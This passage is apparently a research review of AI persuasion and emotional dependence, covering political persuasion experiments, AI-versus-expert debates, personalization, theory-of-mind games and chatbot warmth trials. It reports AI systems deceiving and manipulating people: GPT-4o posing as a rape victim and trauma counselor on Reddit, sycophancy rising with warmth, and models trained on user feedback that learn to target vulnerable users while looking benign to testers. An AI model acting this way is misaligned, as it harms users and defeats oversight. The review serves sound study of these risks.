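Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models from four companies in two experiments with 19,145 Americans. The experiments covered two policies, raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and letting immigrants who are in the country illegally pay the lower college tuition that states charge residents. The main results give the change in the share of people who took the side the model argued for, rather than average movement on a 100-point scale. A person who goes from mild opposition to indifference doesn't count, so these numbers can't be compared with those from the *Science* study.

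In the first experiment, models that argued for lower tuition raised support for it by 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. This is good evidence that a chatbot can persuade people more than an advertisement can, but the video lasted a minute at most, while the chatbot had a median of seven turns and over 600 words. Campaigns pay for advertisements partly because people will usually watch for thirty seconds.

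In the second experiment, four models from late 2025 each argued against participants' existing views. The table gives the effects Chen and colleagues found, in percentage points, under a plain instruction to persuade and under the facts-and-evidence instruction that worked best in the *Science* study.

| Model | Both instructions combined | Plain instruction | Facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
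| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The margins of error on these figures are wide, but Claude also came first in the earlier experiment, and Grok was last or close to it. More surprisingly, asking for facts nearly halved GPT-5's effect, and GPT-5 with the plain instruction did about as well as Claude at its best. When Chen and colleagues had another model rate the conversations for ten strategies, using sources and numbers was unrelated to how much people's views changed. Calls to action, such as suggesting that someone phone their representative, had the strongest association with that change. This doesn't prove that calls to action persuade people, because a chatbot may make them mostly to people who already seem to agree.

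The rule that more facts mean more persuasion fits the models in the *Science* study well, but it is hard to reconcile with these findings. An instruction that helps one model can hurt another, so researchers who test a single instruction may badly underestimate what a model can do. The experiments also show that someone who wants to use ordinary models for political persuasion faces few obstacles. Across both experiments, Chen and colleagues mention only one conversation in which a model declined to take a side, when Claude discussed both sides instead.

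### Models against debaters and fundraisers

Advertisements are a weak comparison for a chatbot because they can't reply. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six commercial models with people who could. Its four experiments involved 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants, who were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Three of the experiments measured opinions on ten British policy questions. More skilled and better prepared humans were more persuasive, but no group matched the models' effect of about 13 points.

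| Persuaders | Advantages | Effect on opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | £10 bonus for the top 10% | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice, £140 an hour | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice, prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | Choice of issues, eight hours of paid research, prizes up to £1,000 | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |

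All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The coaching tool let them argue with the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had shifted the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written at any point. After using it, they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the group.

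The models had an advantage in speed. They replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. So the researchers made some of the models wait as long as a debater and write messages of about the same length. These models were as persuasive as the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than two points. The limits also cut the models' factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

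Consistent with this, participants rated the slowed models about 12 points lower for the strength of their arguments and for how much they taught, but only about 7 points lower for how well the participant felt understood. Because the researchers limited speed and length together, the experiment can't show which matters more. It does suggest that the models outperformed experts because they could deliver more argument, not because they had unusual insight into the person. It also shows that limiting both speed and length can reduce a model's persuasiveness to that of a skilled human, although the ratings suggest that users would learn less.

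Whether participants thought a model had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

Changing people's behavior is harder than changing their stated opinions. In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave each participant a £1 bonus after the conversation and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Participants who talked with a canvasser gave an average of 6.6 pence more than a control group that had talked about something neutral. Those who talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, over three times the canvassers' effect. They also rated Claude as more empathetic than the canvassers.

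The result is impressive, but the donations were small sums that participants had only just received. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, doubts that it generalizes much to real donations. Canvassers often have to persuade strangers to give money every month, which nobody in the experiment had to do. They may also be less persuasive when typing, since they usually speak to people in person.

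Most of the effects also faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, five to ten months after most of the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, neither group's conversations had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

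### From the laboratory to the world

Experiments can pay people to spend 15 minutes arguing with a chatbot about policy, but a campaign has to persuade them to start. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), the Oxford researcher Felix Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and attention the difficult one. He cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is useful, but it is far smaller than one might expect from software that can hold a million conversations at once, because the software does little to reduce the cost of getting people to listen.

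Hackenburg and colleagues share much of this concern. They point out that messages usually differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so reach can matter more than persuasiveness. Their participants were also talking to strangers. A friend or a family doctor starts with the listener's trust, so the models' lead over strangers may not extend to them.

Linch, who writes for the research group Forethought, places current AI systems between the average person and the average professional persuader. This estimate covers many more skills than changing an opinion in a chat, including building relationships and starting mass movements. Judging by the experiments alone, Linch would rate the systems at or above professional level, but sees too little AI persuasion in the world to do so. AISI similarly reported in December 2025 that there was little evidence of anyone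 using such systems to persuade people maliciously at scale.

The lack of visible effects is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who run covert campaigns try to hide them. In one of the few field tests, Linch recounts, researchers in Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to post replies on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The model's accounts did better than about 98% of the forum's users. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that GPT-4o had written in the style of the same forum, the model placed around the 78th percentile. The two scores measure different things, but they don't suggest that the model was less persuasive outside the laboratory. The model also lied about its identity, claiming to be a rape victim on one account and a trauma counselor on another. Scammers have no reason to avoid such tactics, but ethics rules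 keep most experiments from testing them.

The forum's users had asked for an argument, so the Zurich case does not refute Simon's point that a model can be very persuasive once it has someone's attention, but that getting that attention is a separate problem.

Some AI systems already have large audiences who come to them by choice and return. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and that these conversations can shift their views. Personal agents, which act on a user's behalf through the user's own accounts, are also spreading quickly. In October 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with the company's agent, Muse, in a month and a half, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI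 strategy*.

The need to get people's attention therefore mainly limits outsiders, such as a campaign, a foreign government or a scammer, who must first get someone to reply. It offers much less protection against the company that runs the assistant, or anyone who gains control of it. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly warn that developers could tilt public debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Developers would have this power even if every campaign had equal access to the model.

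The user numbers don't show that any of this is happening. People can open an account without trusting the agent, and those who ask one to book a train may have no interest in its opinions. An assistant that kept steering the conversation to politics would probably annoy its users. A companion chatbot designed to keep someone talking has an easier task, because its users have already come to talk. The lonely man in the opening case already knows his chatbot, and it doesn't need 37 facts to persuade him to stay ten minutes longer.

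The man talks to his chatbot most nights, and none of the experiments described here tested a relationship like that. They measured how one conversation, or at most a few, affected people's views on public questions. The effects mostly faded within months, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen them.

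## Does understanding a person make an AI more persuasive?

Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on political persuasion suggest that models change minds mainly by supplying a lot of facts. Personalization added only about half a point to an effect of eight or nine points. If this holds generally, restricting psychological modeling would do little to make AI less persuasive, because a model with no information about its listener could still persuade by supplying many facts. But the models in these experiments had only a few details about each person, and the conversations were all about politics. Other experiments suggest that the value of understanding someone depends on what information the model has about them and on how much people differ in what persuades them.

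### A worked example

Suppose a charity is raising money after a flood. Half the people on its list give out of sympathy, and the other half give when they can see that the money does measurable good. The charity has one message about a family who lost their home, and another about the cost of sheltering each household. A message that matches the recipient's type succeeds with probability h, and the other message with probability l. A model guesses each person's type correctly with probability q and sends the message that fits its guess. The share of people who give is then:

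qh + (1 − q)l = l + (h − l)q

The table gives this share for two charities. Donors to the first respond very differently to the two messages, while donors to the second respond almost alike.

| Accuracy of the guess (q) | h = 0.6, l = 0.2 | h = 0.42, l = 0.38 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (blind guessing) | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 0.57 | 0.428 | 0.403 |
| 0.74 | 0.496 | 0.410 |
| 1.00 (perfect inference) | 0.600 | 0.420 |

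An accuracy of 74% is about what Loconte and colleagues found for automated lie detectors, and 57% is only a little better than chance. Moving from blind guessing to 74% accuracy brings in nearly ten more donations per hundred letters when donors differ a lot, but even perfect accuracy brings in only two more when they hardly differ. The gain over blind guessing is (h − l)(q − 0.5), so it is small if accuracy is close to 50% or if people respond in similar ways.

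A charity could also write one good letter for everybody. If that letter persuades half of each type, tailoring persuades more people only when the model classifies donors correctly more than 75% of the time, even with the donors who differ a lot. An experiment's result therefore depends heavily on whether it compares tailored messages with badly matched ones or with the best general message available.

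### Tailored messages against generic ones

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) made both comparisons in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, using GPT-4 and 8,587 Americans. Participants reported ten attributes, such as their age, religion, occupation and party. Most then read a single message of about 200 words on one of four political issues. GPT-4 wrote the message in real time, with no information about the reader, with up to nine of the reader's real attributes, or with incorrect attributes.

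Generic messages raised support by 6.20 points, correctly tailored messages by 4.83, and wrongly tailored messages by 3.12. The gap between generic and correctly tailored messages could easily be chance, but there was no sign that tailoring helped. On sanctions against China, the generic message did clearly better than the correctly tailored one (11.94 points against 7.29). On support for NATO, correct tailoring worked much better than incorrect tailoring (5.62 points against 0.96), but the generic message did best, at 8.37. Giving GPT-4 nine attributes instead of one made no detectable difference.

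Hackenburg and Margetts suggest several explanations. The best arguments for a policy may appeal to nearly everyone, in which case h and l are close. GPT-4 may also misjudge what a group such as older religious Republicans believes, or may reduce the group to one average opinion and write something stereotyped. In that case q is low even though every fact the model started from was correct.

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reached a much more favorable conclusion about tailoring. Its seven smaller studies, with 1,788 people in total, mostly tailored messages to psychological characteristics such as extraversion or moral values. Of the 33 effects tested, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

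In the most realistic study, the researchers used existing personality scores for 297 participants and asked ChatGPT to write each person an advertisement for a weekend in Rome, aimed at the trait on which that person was furthest from average. Disorganized people, for example, got an advertisement about sleeping in and forgetting schedules. People who saw their tailored advertisement first said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who saw a generic one first. The same method made no significant difference for a pair of Nike sneakers. Matz and colleagues suggest that a trip offers more to personalize than a shoe does, which seems right. An argument for NATO may also offer less to personalize than a trip.

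Most of the other studies compared matched messages with mismatched ones. Participants might see an iPhone advertisement written for extraverts beside one written for introverts, and say which they found more persuasive. Even if extraverts preferred the one written for them, a good general advertisement might have persuaded them more than either. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how much of the effect came from matched messages working better and how much from mismatched ones working worse.

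The two teams also measured different outcomes, with Hackenburg and Margetts measuring support for a policy and Matz and colleagues measuring how persuasive people found a message and how much they said they would pay. When each participant saw only one version of a message, matching raised the persuasiveness ratings but had no detectable effect on how much participants said they would pay. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a similar gap in experiments on charitable giving, where changes to a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected trust and empathy without consistently affecting donations.

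Teeny and Matz responded that the null result was unsurprising because Hackenburg and Margetts had used simple demographics instead of rich psychological traits. Hackenburg and Margetts' *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) calls this objection puzzling, since party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes and are the facts campaigns actually have. Both sides have a point, because someone's party is a good guide to whether they support a policy but may reveal little about which of two arguments for it would move them.

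Matz and colleagues also told some participants that an AI had written the advertisements to suit particular personalities. Matching worked about as well on them as on participants who weren't told. The test covered only one set of phone advertisements, but it suggests that labels may not protect people from tailored messages.

### The debate study and its correction

The most cited evidence for personalization comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people debate a social or political question, such as whether students should wear uniforms, for about ten minutes against GPT-4 or another person. In half the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

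Participants who debated GPT-4 when it had these facts had 81.2% higher odds of moving toward their opponent's view than those in ordinary debates between two people. This means GPT-4 was the more persuasive debater 64.4% of the time when the two were not equally persuasive. Without the facts, GPT-4's persuasiveness did not differ significantly from a human's. Human debaters who received the same facts did no better than those who didn't.

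GPT-4's result was significant with the six facts and not significant without them, but that doesn't show that the facts made it more persuasive. Showing that requires comparing the two versions of GPT-4 directly. The original paper reported a significant difference between them, but Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) withdrew that claim in September 2026 because of a calculation error. In the corrected estimate, the facts raised the odds by 48.7%, with a margin of error running from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase. The 150 debates for each version were too few to distinguish a useless technique from a very powerful one. The experiment is still good evidence that GPT-4 with personal information can out-argue ordinary people, but not that the information was the reason.

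Little other research helps settle the question. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) includes only one study that explicitly used personalization, and notes that most studies had people rate a single message.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

The University of Zurich experiment on r/ChangeMyView comes closer to real life. For some of the replies, a model first inferred the user's age, gender, politics and other attributes from old posts, and a language model then wrote a reply to suit that person. The accounts were more persuasive than nearly all of the forum's users, so models can carry out every step, from reading an unsuspecting stranger's post history to changing their stated opinion.

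The experiment is much weaker evidence that reading the history made the replies persuasive. A comparison with other users can't separate insight from fluent writing, broad knowledge or the patience to write a careful reply to everyone. The accounts' false identities may also have helped, since an invented credential can persuade people without any insight into them. The forum publicly rewards people for changing someone's mind, but we don't know how long any change lasted. After the forum's moderators objected, the researchers said they would not publish their results.

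### When persuading someone requires finding out what they want

In all of these experiments, a model could do well with arguments that work on most people. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* introduced a game called MindGames that makes this very difficult. The persuader has to get a target to choose one of three proposals. If the proposals are about AI policy, for example, each may affect safety, the speed of development and public trust. The target has its own preferences about these effects and doesn't know four of the nine facts about what the proposals would do.

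The target is a simple program that answers questions honestly, volunteers nothing and always picks the proposal that best fits its values. The persuader cannot lie to it. Suppose the persuader wants proposal A, and the target starts out preferring C and is missing four facts. Learning two particular facts would lead the target to choose A, but learning all four would lead it to choose B. The persuader therefore has to ask what the target knows and wants, and then share only the facts that lead it to choose A.

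Humans succeeded in 29% of games, 11% higher than o1-preview, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, which did no better than chance. But when the game displayed the target's knowledge and preferences, so that players didn't have to infer them, o1-preview won 78% of games and humans won 22%. The model was very good at working out which facts would persuade a target when it had this information, but it rarely tried to get the information when it wasn't displayed. In its first message it revealed 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for humans.

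This weakness was easy to fix. When the researchers made o1-preview choose between asking a question and disclosing a fact at each turn, it won 80% of games, although they ran only 20. A hint in the instructions that it might want to ask questions did not help. As with GPT-4.1 in the inspection game, the model seems to have had the ability but not the tendency to use it. That offers little protection, because someone building a persuasion tool can add the same step.

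*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) repeated the game with OpenAI's later model o3, then replaced the program with people. In one version, the people played a role with assigned preferences. In another, they acted on their own views, which the researchers had surveyed. The table shows how often persuaders succeeded.

| Target | Persuader | Had to infer preferences and knowledge | Was told them |
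|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Humans | 29% | 22% |
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| People playing a role | Humans | 34% | 35% |
| People playing a role | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own views | Humans | 37% | 54% |
| People with their own views | o3 | 43% | 94% |

o3 did very badly against the program when it had to infer anything. It did at least as well as human persuaders against people, though it still asked them almost nothing. When it had to infer role-players' preferences, it asked about their knowledge or wishes 0.4 times per game and disclosed 4.4 facts, compared with 1.9 for human persuaders. Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade people without the kind of theory of mind that the original game requires. This fits the earlier finding that models persuade by giving people a lot of information.

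Their title slightly overstates the evidence. Unlike the program, people volunteer what they want, for instance by asking which plan is best for the environment. A model that answers such a question is using information about the person, even if it didn't ask for it. The program also kept its first choice whenever it rated two proposals equally, while people could go along with the persuader without losing anything. Some of o3's improvement may therefore come from how the program handled ties rather than from rhetorical skill.

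The most striking result in the table is that o3's success rate more than doubled, to 94%, when it could see what real people had said they wanted. If that is right, knowing someone's priorities on the issue at hand helps an AI persuade them far more than knowing their age and party. But the figure comes from only 18 games. The rule for excluding games had removed more than half of them, and the improvement was no longer significant when that rule was relaxed.

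A larger replication would be valuable, because many commercial chatbots are closer to the version in which o3 was given the information. The lonely man's companion has months of his messages, and it doesn't need to be good at asking questions he has already answered. If the information matters more than the skill, limiting what a chatbot can remember or look up about its user might reduce its influence more than limiting its ability to reason about minds.

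### Changing beliefs without arguing

A model can also influence what someone believes by arranging what they see. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a benchmark called NCP-ExploreToM. The model has to bring about a particular belief in a character by moving characters and objects around a simulated building, whereas in the false-belief test it only has to predict what a character will believe. To make Liam wrongly believe that Ava is in the break room, for example, it could send them both there, take Liam out and then move Ava somewhere else. Harder tasks involve a belief about another character's belief, or several beliefs at once.

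GPT-5 completed about 80% of the 600 tasks. It was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, who had first passed two simple versions of the task. All the models, like the humans, did better at creating true beliefs than false ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success on a false belief were about a sixth of the odds on a true one. Slater and colleagues see this as a good sign because it suggests that models may be better at honest tasks than deceptive ones. But the gap was much smaller for GPT-5, the strongest model they tested, so it may not persist in better models.

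The researchers also turned each task into questions about what the characters believed. Of the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs, GPT-5 completed 74 by acting but failed the corresponding questions, and on another 62 it answered the questions correctly but failed the task. A developer who used question-and-answer tests to decide which models to restrict could therefore misjudge what a model can do when it can act.

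Success on this benchmark shows that some influence depends on modeling beliefs and hardly at all on the number of facts in a message. A personal agent that sorts someone's email could use the same skill by choosing which messages to put at the top, without writing anything persuasive. But the benchmark's characters go wherever the model sends them and have no goals of their own, so success doesn't show that GPT-5 could influence a suspicious adult in the same way.

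### Training a model to anticipate its listener

Most of the models in these experiments were general-purpose systems that nobody had trained to use information about a listener. Han, Liu and You (2025), in *ToMAP*, did train models for this, using two small open-weight models that had to persuade other language models. Before each message, the persuader received two kinds of help:

1. A list of objections that the listener might have to the claim, which the persuader had generated itself.
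2. An estimate, from a separate small model, of how strongly the listener currently agreed with each objection.

The researchers then rewarded the persuader for each message that increased the listener's agreement. For comparison, they trained the same models with the same kind of reward but without the objections and estimates.

After three messages from each side, the persuader built on Alibaba's Qwen shifted agreement by 17.48 points when it was told what its listener thought and 14.60 when it wasn't. The one built on Meta's Llama shifted it by 24.35 points with this help and 21.76 without it, so modeling the listener added nearly three points in both cases. But rewarding a model for persuading can matter more than telling it what its listener thinks. That training alone raised Llama's shift by more than nine points, from the original model's 12.37 to 21.76.

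The same information did little for models that had not been trained with it. It raised GPT-4o's score from 10.17 to 11.69 and slightly lowered the untrained Qwen model's score. This suggests another reason personalization has looked weak in experiments with people. Hackenburg and Margetts, like Salvi and colleagues, put facts about the person into the instructions of a model that had never been trained to use them. *Think Thrice Before You Speak* pursues the same goal differently, by having its persuasive agent consult records of earlier conversations.

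Modeling the listener did not make the persuader more manipulative in style. The trained Qwen model conceded points, looked for common ground and answered objections in advance more often than the original model did, and it relied less on emotional appeals. This is encouraging, but it may reflect the listeners more than the method. The listeners were language models, which have no fear of abandonment to exploit, and the reward would have favored such an appeal if it had worked. Han and colleagues found that human readers mostly agreed with the listeners' own reports of how far they had been persuaded. This shows that the reports matched the transcripts, but not that the same arguments would work on people.

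The advantage also grew as the conversations got longer. The Qwen persuader trained without information about its listener stopped gaining after a few messages, and its gains then began to shrink. The one that tracked its listener kept gaining, and by the tenth turn it was 10.64 points ahead. If people respond similarly to these listeners, psychological modeling should help least in short conversations with strangers, which is the setting for nearly all the human experiments.

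## How do people become emotionally dependent on an AI?

Emotional dependence, which can grow into emotional capture, develops over weeks or months. The strongest evidence comes from two four-week trials. In one, a friendlier chatbot made people more attached to it even as they came to enjoy it less. In the other, researchers could not tie dependence to any of the features they varied.

### Liking and wanting

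Psychologists distinguish liking an experience, which is the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, which is the drive to seek it out or keep it going. The two usually rise and fall together, but not always. A gambler, for example, may go back to the slot machines every evening long after they stopped being fun.

A lonely man who opens his app each night because he enjoys the conversations, and loses interest when they become dull, isn't dependent on it in any worrying sense. It is more worrying if he finds them dull and still can't skip one. Even that pattern can be harmless. In a long marriage, the early excitement wears off while the attachment deepens, and few people would call this an addiction. But a good marriage gives both partners something besides excitement, such as being understood and looked after. To learn whether attachment to a chatbot is unhealthy, researchers therefore have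 to measure how people fare, as well as how much they enjoy the chatbot and miss it.

### Warmth in measured doses

Comparing users of companion apps with non-users can't show what warmth does by itself, because the two groups differ and the apps differ from ordinary chatbots in many ways. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by varying only how strongly one open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1, sought a relationship with the user. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have life experiences, and shows a personal interest in the user.

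The researchers controlled this behavior with a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activations:

1. Language models wrote thousands of pairs of replies, with one relationship-seeking reply and one relationship-avoiding reply to the same message.
2. The researchers searched for a vector, v, that made the first kind of reply more likely when they added it to the activations partway through the model, and the second kind more likely when they subtracted it.
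3. During conversations, they changed the activations from A to A + λv, where λ sets the dose.

Setting λ to 0 leaves the model as Meta released it, while 1 gives the warmest version in the trial and −1 the coldest. Written instructions would have been easier, but users can override them. Midway through simulated conversations, a request to change style moved the instructed models by about four points on a ten-point scale and the steered models by less than a quarter of a point.

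The main trial began with 2,028 British adults, who matched the census by age, gender and race. About nine in ten finished it. Participants talked to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five doses, a subject (personal topics or debates about British policy), and a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and answered follow-up questions a month later. A third of the main group had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

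The table compares the warm versions (λ above 0) with the cold ones (λ below 0), in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Participants' rating | Warm minus cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could be chance) | Gap stayed about the same |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell for all versions, faster for warmer ones |
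| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for all versions, faster for warmer ones |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only at the start and end |

Engagement, attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship all peaked at a moderate level of warmth, a λ of 0.5. At full strength, people liked the chatbot less and became less attached to it, perhaps because claims of feelings and lived experience seem creepy coming from a machine. Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking was increasing. The median 2025 model was about as warm as their own model at a λ of 0.28. If the same pattern holds for other models, companies that make their chatbots slightly warmer are moving toward the level that produces the most attachment.

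The gap in engagement shrank because people found the warm versions a little less engaging with each session and the cold ones a little more. Meanwhile, they became sadder about stopping, but most of that increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. The increase may therefore be partly a reaction to the ending, and sadness that something is over is only a rough measure of wanting more of it.

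The researchers also observed how people behaved when told, at the end, that the servers would shut down. Participants could either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. In the main trial, 44% chose to say goodbye. The odds were half as high among people who had talked to the chatbot only once, which works out at about 28%. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) gives the same two percentages for a four-week trial with about 2,000 British adults, so it evidently describes this experiment. Gausen appears to describe it too, so neither account is separate evidence.

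Some of the goodbyes were probably just politeness. Many people also said goodbye to the coldest version, so the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly on average. But people who said goodbye reported far more sadness about stopping than those who didn't (66 points versus 36), which suggests that saying goodbye reflected more than politeness.

Kirk and colleagues then sorted participants by whether their liking for the chatbot and their wanting, meaning how sad they were to stop, rose or fell. Both rose for 45% of people and fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more without becoming sadder to stop. The remaining 23% became sadder to stop while liking it less, which the researchers call a signal of dependency. That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes people who spent the month debating policy with a cold chatbot and the sorting counts any rise or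 fall, however slight. The effect of warmth itself was much smaller. About one more person showed the dependency pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one. When personal conversations with a warm version were compared with policy debates with a cold one, it was one more for every 11.

Gausen calls the pattern "addiction-like", which is stronger than the evidence supports. In most addictions a larger dose deepens dependence, but here the largest dose put people off. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a review of 12 studies of bonds with chatbots and robots. The reviewers found that these bonds can be meaningful, but that the studies do not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction.

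The attachment also brought no measurable benefit. People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm version, but this lift shrank over the month, and warmth had no detectable effect on their emotional health or social connection. People who discussed personal topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who debated policy, but this seems to be because the debaters improved rather than because the others got worse. A month of confiding in a chatbot may therefore do little harm in itself, but take up time people could have spent more usefully.

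### Telling it things

When two people get to know each other, they usually take turns revealing things about themselves, starting with small ones. A relationship-seeking chatbot imitates this by making up experiences and feelings to share. But people may open up without this encouragement. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants' comfort with sharing personal thoughts averaged 68 out of 100 across all versions of the chatbot, well above the other measures of attachment, and warmth added only 2.5 points.

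The topic made more difference. People assigned to personal topics were 6.7 points more comfortable sharing such thoughts than people who debated policy, and the gap grew from about four points in the first week to nine in the fourth. They also scored 8.6 points higher on reliance, which here means acting on what the chatbot said or wishing they could bring it their problems between sessions. Some difference in reliance is unsurprising, since a policy debate gives people little advice to act on.

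Confiding in a chatbot can give the company that runs it leverage in two ways. Someone who has spent months explaining their family and fears to one chatbot would have to start again with another, so they may stay even if the other is better. The company also has a record of where that person is vulnerable. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) describes a trial in which 233 people discussed hypothetical financial and emotional decisions with an AI agent. People who talked to manipulative agents were significantly more likely to shift toward harmful options than those who talked to a neutral one. The researchers included emotional decisions because these involve vulnerabilities such as low self-esteem and peer pressure.

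Participants had nothing at stake in these decisions and might have been more careful with real money or a real relationship. The trial suggests that a manipulator wouldn't have to wait months for an attachment to form, but it doesn't test whether attachment makes people easier to exploit.

### Always available

A friend has to sleep and may get tired of hearing about the same problem, but the lonely man's chatbot will answer at two in the morning for as many nights as he likes. This may comfort him, but it also removes the limits that would otherwise lead him to go to bed or talk to someone else. Kirk and colleagues could not test the effect of unlimited access because their participants had one short session a day.

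*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 participants chose how much to use ChatGPT. The trial collected more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use. According to the companion paper *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), they registered their main questions in advance, which makes it harder to search the data for a result afterwards.

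None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. People who trusted the chatbot more, or found it more socially attractive, also tended to be more dependent on it.

MIT Media Lab describes the trial as a way to identify the causal effects of features such as a model's personality, but the trial's main finding is a correlation. Heavy use may make people lonelier by replacing time with friends. It is just as plausible that loneliness makes people use a chatbot more, and both could be true of the man in the opening case. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different amounts of use.

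The two trials also seem to disagree about personal conversations, which increased reliance in Kirk and colleagues' trial but had no significant effect on dependence in Fang and colleagues' trial. This may be partly because Fang and colleagues had only about 330 people on each kind of topic, compared with about 1,000 in the other trial, so they could have missed a modest effect. They also used a questionnaire about emotional dependence, which is more serious than wanting to ask a chatbot for advice. Neither trial found that making a chatbot more engaging or more personal made people significantly more or less lonely.

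### Training on approval

A company can encourage dependence without intending to. Developers typically train chatbots on the replies that people prefer in single interactions. In Kirk and colleagues' study, warmer versions of the chatbot scored 11 points higher on how engaging they were after the first session, but only four points higher after the twentieth. Training on first impressions therefore favors warmth more than the same users would after a month.

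It may favor flattery as well. Kirk and colleagues tested their steered model for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The score rose from 37% at the coldest setting tested to 89% at the warmest, though both settings were more extreme than any used in the trial. The lonely man would enjoy the company of a chatbot that always agreed with him, and his friends might seem difficult by comparison.

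In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, similar to the thumbs-up ratings in a chatbot app. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make highly rewarded replies more likely, with the feedback as the reward. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better feedback. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

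A model that manipulates only vulnerable users is hard to catch. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a tester who reads the conversations of 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance of including no vulnerable users, in which case every transcript will look fine. With 100 users, the chance is still 13%. Testers would do better to look for people who seem vulnerable and read their conversations first, but this requires some of the same psychological modeling that the manipulative model uses.

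Because the users were simulated, the experiments show what this kind of training can produce, but not how often commercial chatbots behave this way. Simulated users may also reveal their weaknesses more clearly than people do.

### Pressure at the moment of leaving

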